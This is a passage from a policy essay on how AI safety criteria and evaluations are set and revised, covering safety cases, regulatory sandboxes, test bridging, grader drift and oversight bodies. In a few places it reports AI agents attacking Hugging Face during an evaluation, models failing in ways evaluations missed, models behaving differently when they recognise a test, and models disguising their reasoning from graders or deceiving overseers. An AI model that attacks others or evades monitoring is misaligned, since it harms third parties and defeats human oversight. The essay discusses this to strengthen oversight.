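By early December, no decision accepting or rejecting an alternative means of compliance appears to have become public, so companies can't tell how much evidence the Commission expects. The first company to rely on a really new method will be in the same position as the medical device pioneers Stern studied, who waited longest because nobody had yet decided what evidence to ask for.

Some companies want to be able to relax a safeguard if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model without it, because their own model would then add little risk. The trade magazine article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office will accept such "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof. That seems right, because if each company could use the least careful competitor as its reference, the whole industry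 could become less safe even if every comparison were accurate.

### From Piper Alpha to the safety case

Equivalence needs a reference, and some methods have no sensible one. A safety case starts from the danger instead.

On 6 July 1988, a gas leak led to explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 men died. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator write a safety case, a document that works out how its own installation could fail and shows that the danger is under control. Britain's nuclear plants and some chemical works already had to produce similar documents. Under the older offshore rules, inspectors had largely checked equipment against detailed requirements.

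Britain made this a legal duty in 1992. The operator writes the case and sends it to the regulator, and may not run the installation until the regulator accepts it. If the regulator rejects it, the operator has to change the installation or provide better evidence.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case's claim to a given context. An argument made for a hospital with experienced radiologists may not hold for one where none are on duty at night.

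### A small safety case

For example, the claim for the hospital's referral safeguard is that, in this hospital and with its current scanners, the software and the doctors together miss no more than 1 per cent of diseased scans (all figures are invented). The hospital sets the same limit for conventional software.

The argument is that a diseased scan can be missed in only two ways. The software can wrongly clear it, or it can refer the scan to a doctor who misses the disease. The claim holds if these errors are rare enough in total.

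The evidence comes from 2,000 scans of patients whose disease other tests have confirmed. The software flags 1,692 of them, refers 300 and wrongly clears 8, a miss rate of 0.4 per cent. Because 2,000 scans are only a sample, the developer also calculates an upper limit for the true rate, which is about 0.72 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The developer concludes that the software is safe enough.

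A reviewer then asks what happened to the 300 referred scans. The developer had assumed that doctors would catch every one. The hospital checks and finds that they missed 6, which raises the upper limit to 1.09 per cent. The case fails, even though every number in the first version was correct. The hospital then has a second doctor read each referred scan, and the two doctors together miss only one.

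| Version of the case | Diseased scans missed, out of 2,000 | Upper limit on the miss rate | Within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 8 | 0.72% | Yes |
| Software and one doctor | 14 | 1.09% | No |
| Software and two doctors | 9 | 0.79% | Yes |

A new scanner might also produce so many unfamiliar images that the doctors fall behind, and tired doctors might miss more. The developer can't tell from the existing data whether this will happen, so the case should state when it stops being valid, for instance if the hospital replaces a scanner or the software refers more than 20 per cent of scans.

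The accepted test would have rejected this software outright, and waiving the test would have revealed nothing about the doctors. The argument made it possible to find what was missing, but only because a reviewer asked an awkward question.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work on tasks for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. A safety case built only on the original evaluations could have reached the wrong conclusion even if every detail in it was accurate.

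### Safety cases for AI

Researchers began to adapt the idea to advanced AI in earnest in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or that AI advisers that have earned trust judge it safe.

The first type is failing as models improve, as Anthropic found with its quick biology tests. The third type is hard to support if models behave differently when they recognise a test. So a lot depends on controls, such as monitors and sealed-off test environments.

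*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Development includes training, so a developer would have to consider danger well before it had a finished product to test. Two years later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which suggests that Buhl and colleagues were right to include development.

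By 2025, some companies had promised to write such arguments. The blog post *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a commitment to an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The reviewers of these plans sat on company bodies, such as Google DeepMind's safety councils and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, so the companies would be judging their own arguments.

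OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, went further and proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability, and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

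The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises what the documents should cover. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own test environments to find weaknesses, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. A live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models.

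Most of these items would suit many kinds of model, but some assume a particular technique. For example, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to disguise it. The developer of a model that reasons without text would meet this guideline automatically, because the model has no written steps to hide from the grader. But the developer would not have dealt with the underlying danger that overseers cannot tell what the model is planning. A safety case should therefore address the danger itself and treat each listed technique as one possible way to do so.

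Seven weeks later, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. That may be rapid progress, or the company may now use the term for something less demanding than the ideal it described in September. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The committee is further from the product teams than the advisory group is, but still part of the same organisation.

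At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed common standards that would require a company to prove it has adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the standards should cover different technical approaches, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce them.

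Even a standard that allows different approaches needs a rule for when it applies. OpenAI favours using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If a new method made a model more dangerous without improving its predictions, developers could therefore avoid having to provide a case unless the other evaluations detected the change.

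### When the case becomes paperwork

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed about a year and a half earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

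He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years. They ended up documenting what they already believed. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the job was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not do enough to challenge this.

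Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that bias is partly built into safety cases, because someone who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe, and pointed out that there was little careful evidence that safety cases improve safety. Her criticism applies even more strongly to AI companies, which write their cases under commercial pressure and understand their systems less well than engineers understand aircraft.

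Defenders of safety cases can rightly reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one, but if safety cases work only when they are done well, there has to be some way of making people do them well. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming them "risk cases", to keep attention on the danger, and wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the equipment. A short case is easier to challenge because a critic doesn't have to search thousands of pages for the weak assumption.

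Another remedy is to pay an independent critic to argue that the method is unsafe. Some invented figures show how much this could help. Suppose 60 per cent of new methods are sound, and developers can write a convincing case for 90 per cent of the sound methods and 60 per cent of the unsafe ones. Then 69 per cent of the methods with convincing cases are sound, so the assessor has learned rather little from the case. If a critic then examines each convincing case, and defeats 70 per cent of those for unsafe methods and 10 per cent of those for sound ones, 87 per cent of the remaining methods are sound.

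That is a large improvement, but given the stakes in the earlier decision example, an assessor should accept a method only if it is at least 91 per cent likely to be sound. Where mistakes would be very harmful, even a case that has held up against a good critic's objections may need support from a direct test or a limited trial.

Critics also need to see the choices behind a case. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that AI companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that these decisions shape the result. Lena proposes that companies be required to disclose these choices in a public list, but remain free to make them as they like. Lena says companies don't currently have to disclose them as decisions. This is a little too strong, because companies that sign the EU code must record their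 key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. But officials have to know what to ask for, and outside critics don't see the records at all.

Disclosure would help most with stopping rules. A developer that keeps testing until the latest results look good gains the same unfair advantage as one that chooses its criterion after seeing the results.

### Trying a method under supervision

*National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes a regulatory sandbox as a supervised space in which companies can test an innovation in real conditions before they sell it. Sandboxes suit methods whose main uncertainty is about use in practice. In a trial, the hospital could learn whether its doctors keep up with the referrals, which stored scans cannot show.

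Under Articles 57 and 58 of the EU AI Act, a company developing an AI system can apply to test it in a regulatory sandbox, a trial supervised by a public authority. The authority should decide within three months. The two agree on a plan that covers what the company will test, for how long and with what protections. Small firms generally take part for free. The authority gives guidance during the trial, and can suspend or end it if a serious risk appears that the company can't reduce.

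At the end of the trial, the company gets a report on what it did and learned. Assessors must look favourably on this report and use it to speed up their work within reason, but the report isn't an approval. A company that followed the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith won't be fined under the Act for violations during the trial, but it still has to compensate anyone it harms. This division seems good because the company can be open with officials without fearing a fine and still has a financial reason to protect the patients.

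So far, few European companies have had the chance. Lawmakers have moved the deadline for every member state to have a sandbox from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites research for the European Parliament that found only Spain had one running in August 2025. Five countries were setting theirs up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced no plans. Spain's had hosted 12 high-risk systems. These figures are over a year old, so more sandboxes may have opened since, but the postponement suggests that many countries weren't ready.

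CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office can now set up a sandbox at EU level too, with priority for small companies. CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), written when this was still a proposal, gave 2028 as the expected start. In September 2026, the Commission also proposed non-binding common principles for national sandboxes of all kinds, which Divissenko sees as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If authorities shared what they learned, a developer might not have to explain a new method to each country's regulator separately.

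Other governments similarly distinguish a trial from an approval. In Vietnam, rules that took effect in 2026 allow controlled testing of AI systems. Việt Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* explains that a ministry or a provincial authority issues a certificate that sets the trial's area, scale and duration and the circumstances that would end it. The company gets no automatic right to use the system afterwards.

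Dubai opened an AI sandbox in October 2026 that may offer exemptions from existing rules if the relevant authorities agree. Applicants need at least a basic working product that they are ready to sell, according to WAM's *Dubai Future Foundation launches AI Sandbox* (2026). These requirements would suit the hospital software but exclude most early research, which may need help sooner.

### What Britain's financial sandbox achieved

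The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. In 2016, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox where selected companies try new services on a limited number of customers. It admitted companies in groups, so researchers could compare those already admitted with similar companies that had not entered.

Giulio Cornelli and other economists studied the scheme and found that companies raised about 15 per cent more capital after they entered, and that their chance of raising any went up by about half. They were also more likely to survive and filed more patents. This seems to be partly because investors knew more about a company that a regulator had examined, and because the company faced lower regulatory costs.

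The regulator chose companies it considered promising, and a comparison between groups can't fully remove the effect of that choice. More importantly, these results measure how well companies did, not whether their customers were safer. A sandbox could raise investment by helping sound products reach the market or by making unsound ones seem more credible because a regulator was involved. Anyone evaluating an AI sandbox should also follow the systems after they leave and compare their failures with those of systems that took the ordinary route.

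Small trials miss rare harms. If a system seriously harms one patient in 2,000, there is about a 78 per cent chance that a trial with 500 patients will include no such case. Regulators also cannot test whether a model helps attackers build a biological weapon by giving it to real attackers.

### Choosing a route

The table compares the three routes. Its entries are rough judgments because nobody seems to have put the same AI method through all three.

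| Route | Cost | Speed | Risk of false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence clause | Moderate if the old and new methods share a measure, otherwise high | Fast if the company may go ahead and report, unpredictable if officials must agree first | Moderate, and higher if the reference method is poor or the margin generous |
| Safety case | High, because both the developer and the assessor need experts | Probably months for the first case of its kind | High if the developer picks the reviewers, lower with an independent critic |
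| Regulatory sandbox | Low fees for small firms in the EU, but considerable staff time on both sides | Slow, with up to three months for a decision and then the trial | Low for common harms that appear during the trial, high for rare or delayed ones |

Developers can combine a supervised trial with a comparison to conventional software. For example, a hospital testing a new method for reading scans can compare it with conventional software, since both can miss diseased scans. The hospital could first run a supervised trial to see how its doctors cope with the new method, and then use the results to show that the hospital misses no more disease than it did before.

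A looped model that reasons partly without text is a harder case. It can't be compared with an older oversight method that has the same known failure rate, and a small trial is unlikely to reveal whether it would deceive its overseers when the stakes are high. Its developer would need a safety case, with evidence that monitors can catch specified kinds of misbehaviour without relying on the text. An independent critic should have access to the model as well as the safety case, because the most useful objection may come from an experiment the developer didn't think of.

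## How can criteria be revised without lowering the bar?

A safety case lets one developer argue for one method. If ten developers make similar cases for looped models, assessors shouldn't have to judge each from scratch. A standards body can then write a new criterion based on what the assessors have learned. But any revision could also make the criterion easier to pass for no good reason.

A revision lowers the bar if it lets through systems more dangerous than the old criterion was meant to allow. The pass mark alone is an unreliable sign of this. A committee that adopts a harder test may need to cut the mark from 80 to 55 to require the same level of safety, and keeping the mark at 80 while making the questions easier lowers the bar.

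### Deciding when to revise

The simplest tool is a scheduled review. In *AI Security Priorities*, which draws on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) want regular review built into AI security standards. Some of them work for companies that sell security testing or monitoring, and they disclose that those companies could benefit. A fixed date protects against neglect, but AI capabilities can change a lot between reviews. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, which means it grows about eightfold between annual reviews.

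An accident or a change in how a company trains its models can also trigger a review. Bisconti and Galisai want providers to write down in advance which changes to a system require a new evaluation, to avoid disputes later. Such triggers fail when nobody notices the event, such as a leak of test questions. Companies may also keep quiet about accidents. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents and that standards bodies update their standards as trends appear.

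An expiry date forces evaluators to decide what to do with an ageing test. As an invented example, suppose 2 per cent of a test's remaining secret questions leak each month, and the evaluators will tolerate 10 per cent in total. About 9.6 per cent will have leaked after five months and 11.4 per cent after six, so the test should expire after five. It is harder to decide what to do if no replacement is ready by then. Letting the duty to test lapse would remove the bar entirely, while stopping approvals would delay sound methods. It would usually be safer to keep the old test as a minimum and ask for additional evidence until a replacement is ready.

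Lawmakers can also let an official body change a threshold without a new law. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can amend the threshold of 10^25 training operations. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

This is much faster than passing new legislation, but it makes a threshold easier to loosen as well as to tighten. The Act allows changes that keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 operations to cover only the few leading models again, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would no longer be automatically presumed to pose systemic risk, even though it would be as dangerous as before.

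### Separating the parts that change quickly

Committees can limit how much they have to revise by putting pass marks and operating conditions in a separate profile for each sector, as Bisconti and Galisai suggest. If hospitals bought a new type of scanner, medical experts could then revise their profile without reopening the general standard.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), which examines how to assess robustness under the AI Act, proposes similar layers. It also recommends that the general standard include minimum requirements for evidence, and that its mandatory parts leave no room for arbitrary choices. This matters because a general standard without a profile has no pass mark, so a company could follow it perfectly and still decide for itself how many errors are acceptable. Bisconti and Galisai warn of another gap, in which the authority for a sector and the authority for digital technology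 each assume the other is checking something.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a profile of this kind for AI and cybersecurity. It adds AI-specific priorities to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework without changing the framework itself. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* points out that the profile isn't binding but could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. A document that is easy to revise because it has little legal weight can gain that weight later without the checks that a formal standard goes through.

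### Measure 1.3 of the EU code

Measure 1.3 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a company to reassess its safety framework every 12 months, counting from when it puts a model on the market. The company must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will undermine, the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it.

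The code gives three examples of such grounds:

- The company is about to change how it develops models, and can reasonably foresee that this will make the risks of at least one model unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are already unacceptable. It can involve the company's own models or similar ones.
- The risks have changed materially or are likely to, perhaps because a safeguard has become less effective or a model has gained new capabilities.

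Including near misses and similar models is valuable because companies can learn from each other's accidents. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, any other signatory that ran similar agents in similar tests arguably had grounds to review its framework at once.

In the assessment, the company first considers whether its processes suit the risks of its models, given how it expects to develop and sell models over the next 12 months. It then lists any times it did not follow the framework, explains why, and plans remedies for any lapses that could happen again. Separating these steps is sensible because a company that misses a deadline may be tempted to conclude that the deadline was too short. Under Measure 1.3, it must record the lapse whatever it decides about the rule.

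If a company updates its framework, it must add a changelog that explains how and why, with a version number and a date. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the updated framework within five business days of confirming the update. The code also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. If the estimates are accurate enough, evaluators can start building the next test before anyone needs it.

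Measure 1.3 lets the company itself judge whether it has grounds for an early review. It also doesn't require the company to apply the old and new criteria to the same model, so its changelog could contain good reasons for a change without showing that a model fails the old criterion and passes the new one. The framework must remain "at least state-of-the-art", which offers some protection, but if all the leading companies loosened a criterion, the state of the art might loosen too. Measure 1.3 also covers only the companies' frameworks. Under the AI Act, the AI Office is to encourage reviews of the code itself "as appropriate", but the Act sets no interval.

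### The slow making of European standards

A company can update its framework in weeks, but a European standard takes years. According to a timeline published by the Council of the EU, the original deadline for the AI standards was April 2025. The European Commission then moved it to August 2026, when the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin, and delivery was projected for even later. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the standards bodies themselves said they were behind schedule.

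Adam Leon Smith writes in his newsletter that the standards are complex, the standards bodies have limited resources, and the committee is one of the largest and most diverse in Europe, so agreement takes time. He adds that the Act includes requirements that no international standard covered, so the committee could not simply adopt existing text.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work by skipping the final vote on a draft if the public enquiry went well (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version, which the committee would start preparing immediately after publication. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. CMS reports that critics, including some of the drafters, believe a smaller drafting group and compressed steps weaken consensus and could seriously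 harm standardisation.

Publishing a standard first and correcting it later can work if the second version comes quickly. But by then companies will have organised their compliance around the first, and many will resist changes. Even EN 18286, the quality management standard, took almost a year to go from public enquiry to legal effect, and a revised version would need a new review by the Commission. The risk management standard was further behind and was only a draft for enquiry in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

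To deal with the delay, the European Commission first proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, starting with December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. They published the change as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of these duties were due to begin.

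A conditional start would have spared companies from having to comply before they knew how. It would also have let companies whose experts help write the standards postpone their own duties by working slowly. Fixed dates remove the incentive to delay, but the duties will now apply whether or not the standards are ready.

The new dates did not weaken the requirements. But if an AI system screens someone's job application in early 2027, that person won't have the protection that lawmakers had promised from August 2026. For people who apply during those 16 months, the postponement has much the same effect as a lower bar.

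### NIST's "zero drafts"

NIST is trying to save time by doing more of the work before a standards committee meets. In its "zero drafts" project, NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments and writes as thorough a draft as it can. It then submits the draft to a private standards body, whose members can still change it. People who would never join a committee can comment by email or at listening sessions.

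The project began in March 2025 and has produced modest results so far. NIST picked two of four possible topics, which were testing and how to document AI models and datasets. It released its first full public draft, on documentation, in July 2026. For testing, it asked for comments on an outline by September 2025 and still had only an outline at the end of July 2026. It had yet to submit either document to a standards body. In the presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards group, treats it as an open question whether the process will produce standards faster. A January 2026 NIST report suggests ways to measure the impact of AI standards, which may eventually help answer that question.

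NIST's testing outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, covers specific testing methods only in an appendix because they are so diverse and some are immature. A general framework won't need rewriting each time a method changes, but it also can't set a limit on how many tumours a hospital's AI system may miss.

### Bridging the old test and the new

Before switching to a new test, evaluators can run both the old and new tests on the same reference systems. This is called bridging, and exam boards do something similar to make results from different exams comparable.

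Suppose an old test has a pass mark of 80, and evaluators run five systems through it and its replacement. (All the scores are invented.)

| System | Old test | Old verdict | New test | Verdict with a mark of 55 | Verdict with a mark of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | Fail | 30 | Fail | Fail |
| B | 70 | Fail | 42 | Fail | Fail |
| C | 78 | Fail | 52 | Fail | **Pass** |
| D | 82 | Pass | 58 | Pass | Pass |
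| E | 90 | Pass | 70 | Pass | Pass |

Every system scores lower on the new test, so all five would fail if the pass mark stayed at 80. With a mark of 55, the same systems would pass and fail as before. That mark is also a natural choice because it lies halfway between the new scores of C and D, as 80 did between their old ones. With a mark of 50, C would pass without having improved. A mark of 60 would fail D, which might be justified, but the committee should then say that it is raising the bar.

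This works only if the scores are precise enough. If the new test has 200 questions and C can answer 52 per cent of questions like these, C still has about a 22 per cent chance of scoring 55 per cent or more by luck. With 2,000 questions, the chance is less than half a per cent.

Evaluators who replace only some of the questions face a related problem. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes a distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. If the hospital's software reads 94 per cent of 1,000 scans correctly, its accuracy on similar scans could easily be 1.5 percentage points higher or lower. A drop to 93 per cent on a fresh set therefore wouldn't show that the software had got worse or that the new scans were harder.

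Evaluators also have to make this comparison while they still have working copies of the reference systems, which companies may withdraw, and while the old test still separates them. If all five systems had scored 99 on the old test, the comparison would barely help evaluators decide where to put the new mark. The match between scores may also fail for a new kind of system. If A to E all write out their reasoning, evaluators can't assume that 80 on the old test corresponds to 55 on the new one for a looped model.

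Sometimes the two tests rank systems differently. If C had scored 60 on the new test and D had scored 50, no pass mark could keep both verdicts, and the committee would have to find out which test was wrong.

Bridging cannot repair an old test that never measured safety. Suppose the old test counted refusals, and C failed because it gave safe partial answers to risky questions. A mark chosen to preserve the old verdicts would preserve this mistake. Toxicologists similarly preserve the errors of animal tests when they judge a new method by its agreement with them. Evaluators then need evidence from outside both tests, such as confirmed accidents or expert judgments of whether the answers would help someone do harm. The committee should decide how much harm is acceptable, set the new mark accordingly, and expect some verdicts to change. If it publishes each changed verdict with the reason,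 outsiders can see whether the changes all favour the same companies.

### Has the system changed, or the judge?

If an AI model grades the answers, updating the grader can change the results even if the questions stay the same. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to tell the effects of changes in the grader from those of changes in the system being graded. It covers AI systems that help to improve themselves or their successors, where both the system and its grader may change between versions.

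They write the measured risk of a system S as r(S; J, E), where J is the judge and E the test environment. To find out whether an update made the system more dangerous, evaluators hold the judge and the environment fixed at reference versions, J* and E*, and calculate:

r(new system; J*, E*) − r(old system; J*, E*)

A positive result means the measured risk went up. To find out whether the judge has changed, evaluators have both versions of the judge score the same saved system.

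In the following invented example, each cell gives the share of answers that a judge calls harmful.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 6% | 3% |
| This year's model | 8% | 4% |

A company that scored each year's model with that year's judge would report a fall in harmful answers from 6 to 4 per cent, even though this year's model is worse according to either judge. The apparent improvement comes from the change of judge, since the new one labels only half as many of last year's answers harmful. The new judge may be too lenient, or the old one may have been too strict. The table doesn't show which, so people would have to read the answers on which the judges disagree.

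Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed judge will miss new kinds of failure. They recommend keeping the old references for comparison while using newer tests to search for unknown problems. Evaluators should report the two results separately, because a newly discovered failure may also exist in older models. They can check this by running the new test on saved copies of those models.

The paper offers a framework but doesn't show how well it works in practice. It also leaves a serious problem unsolved. Nobody knows how many failures remain undiscovered, so evaluators can't calculate what share of all failures a test has found. Two judges trained on similar data can also share a blind spot, in which case their agreement is weak evidence.

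### Two real revisions

In January 2026, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which revised its measure of how long a task AI models can complete. METR enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and roughly doubled the number of tasks that take a person more than eight hours. It also re-estimated earlier models' results on the new set. GPT-5's time horizon rose from about two and a quarter hours to more than three and a half, although the model had not changed. Anyone who compared GPT-5's old figure with a newer model's figure on the new set would have overestimated the progress between them.

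Two months later, METR corrected the statistical model it uses to turn results into time horizons. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reports that the correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. If a rule had required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 300 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5 would have needed them in January, when its horizon was put at 320 minutes. A full 20 per cent reduction would lower that to 256 minutes, and the model would no longer need them. A rule that relies on such a measurement should therefore specify which version it uses and what happens to earlier decisions after a correction.

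In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI updated its FrontierMath benchmark to deal with errors in 42 per cent of the problems. The hardest tier, which originally had 50 problems, had 43 after the update. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safety, so the errors did not lead anyone to approve a dangerous system.

Similar errors in a test of dangerous capabilities would be more worrying. If 10 per cent of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would score only 90 per cent, and a rule that required safeguards at 95 per cent would never apply to it. Correcting the key would restore the bar by raising the scores of capable models and bringing some of them under the rule. It is encouraging that METR and Epoch AI both published their corrections, since each had to admit that earlier figures were unreliable.

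### Plans approved in advance

The FDA can approve some changes to medical devices before they happen. A device's maker normally needs new clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works poorly for AI, because developers often want to retrain a model when they get new data. In late 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device.

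According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance, such a plan for AI software has three parts. The maker describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. Other significant changes go through the usual process.

For the hospital's scan reader, a plan might let the developer retrain the software on images from two new scanners. The updated version would have to flag at least 93 per cent of diseased scans in a separate set, and do no worse than before for older or younger patients. The developer could not use the plan to add a new disease. (The details are invented.)

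Evaluators could write a similar plan for a test, before they know which systems a revision would help. It might contain:

- The changes it allows, such as replacing leaked questions, adding harder tasks of the same kind or updating the grading model. It would not allow changes to the acceptable level of harm or to what happens when a system fails.
- The events that prompt a change, such as a tenth of the questions leaking.
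- The saved systems for bridging, including some that experts have confirmed to be unsafe, and the number of questions needed for a reliable comparison.
- A rule for accepting the new version. The confirmed unsafe systems must still fail, for example, and the evaluators must explain any other changed verdict with evidence from outside the two tests.
- A way to return to the old version, and a duty to recheck recent approvals if the new one turns out to be faulty.

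A plan for revising criteria needs a limit on the total change as well as on each revision. Suppose 5 per cent of unsafe systems pass the original test, and each revision may raise that share by up to one percentage point. After eight revisions, 13 per cent could pass, even though every revision stayed within its limit. Evaluators can catch this by comparing each version with the original as well as with the one before it.

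The FDA can approve a plan because the maker of software that reads medical scans knows fairly well what the next version will do. Evaluators of general AI models can plan for leaked questions and for harder versions of familiar tasks. They could hardly have planned for agents that break into another company during an evaluation, and a test for a danger like that would still need a full revision.

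## Who should decide when the criteria change?

Somebody has to decide when a test needs a full revision and then write the new version. Suppose a criterion requires a model's reasoning to be readable. A company that builds looped models would want to replace it with a test of how often monitors catch misbehaviour, while a competitor whose models write out all their reasoning may prefer to keep it. The people who decide need to understand the technology and act before the question is out of date. They should have no stake in either company and should be accountable for their mistakes.

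The table compares six candidates. Its entries are rough judgments, and a well-run regulator could easily do better than a badly run board.

| Who decides | Knowledge | Speed | Independence from developers | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Low, depends on advisers | Usually years | Fairly high, despite lobbying | High, through elections |
| Regulator | Moderate, if it can hire experts | Months to years | Fairly high, with some risk of capture | Fairly high, through courts and ministers |
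| Standards committee | High | Usually years | Mixed, since companies supply many of the experts | Low |
| Developer | Highest for its own models | Weeks | None | Low |
| Licensed private assessor | High, if it gets access | Weeks to months | Depends on who pays | Moderate, if it can lose its licence |
| Dedicated board | Potentially high | Months, if it has permanent staff | Depends on who funds and appoints it | Moderate, if a government approves its standards |

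None of the six is good at everything, so most proposals divide the work among several of them.

### Regulatory markets

Since 2019, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, have argued for what they call regulatory markets. A government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to work out how to achieve it. Developers have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government checks the results and can take a licence away.

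The government might require hospitals that use scan-reading software to miss no more than 1 per cent of diseased scans. One private regulator might ask for calibration curves, and another might test the software together with the doctors who use it. A developer whose software refers unfamiliar scans to a doctor could go to the second regulator without waiting for a national standard to change. If that regulator's approach worked, others would probably copy it.

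A government overseeing private regulators would need years of results to tell a strict one from a lenient one, unless it rechecked some of the approved systems itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that two regulators each approve 20 systems a year. The strict one lets through one unsafe system, the lenient one lets through four, and each unsafe system has a 10 per cent chance of causing visible harm within a year. After a year, the lenient regulator would still have a clean record about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the strict one.

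### What California signed

California considered something like a regulatory market but did not adopt one. The first version of bill SB 813, in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become one of them, according to an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee. By mid-2026, the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards, according to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The version the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither the certification powers nor the commission.

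The signed text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant must list the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency considers the applicant's expertise and independence, but the law doesn't require the agency to prescribe a test for AI systems.

SB 813 follows Hadfield and Clark in letting approved private bodies use different tests, but it leaves out the other two parts of their idea. It sets no safety outcome, and it explicitly does not require developers to hire one of these bodies. A developer might still hire one, because an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

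Each organisation decides for itself when its tests should change. It must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods. The agency must review its own criteria "regularly", but has no fixed interval for doing so. Letting each organisation decide gives novel methods a chance, but a developer with an unsafe method could look for the organisation whose tests are easiest to pass.

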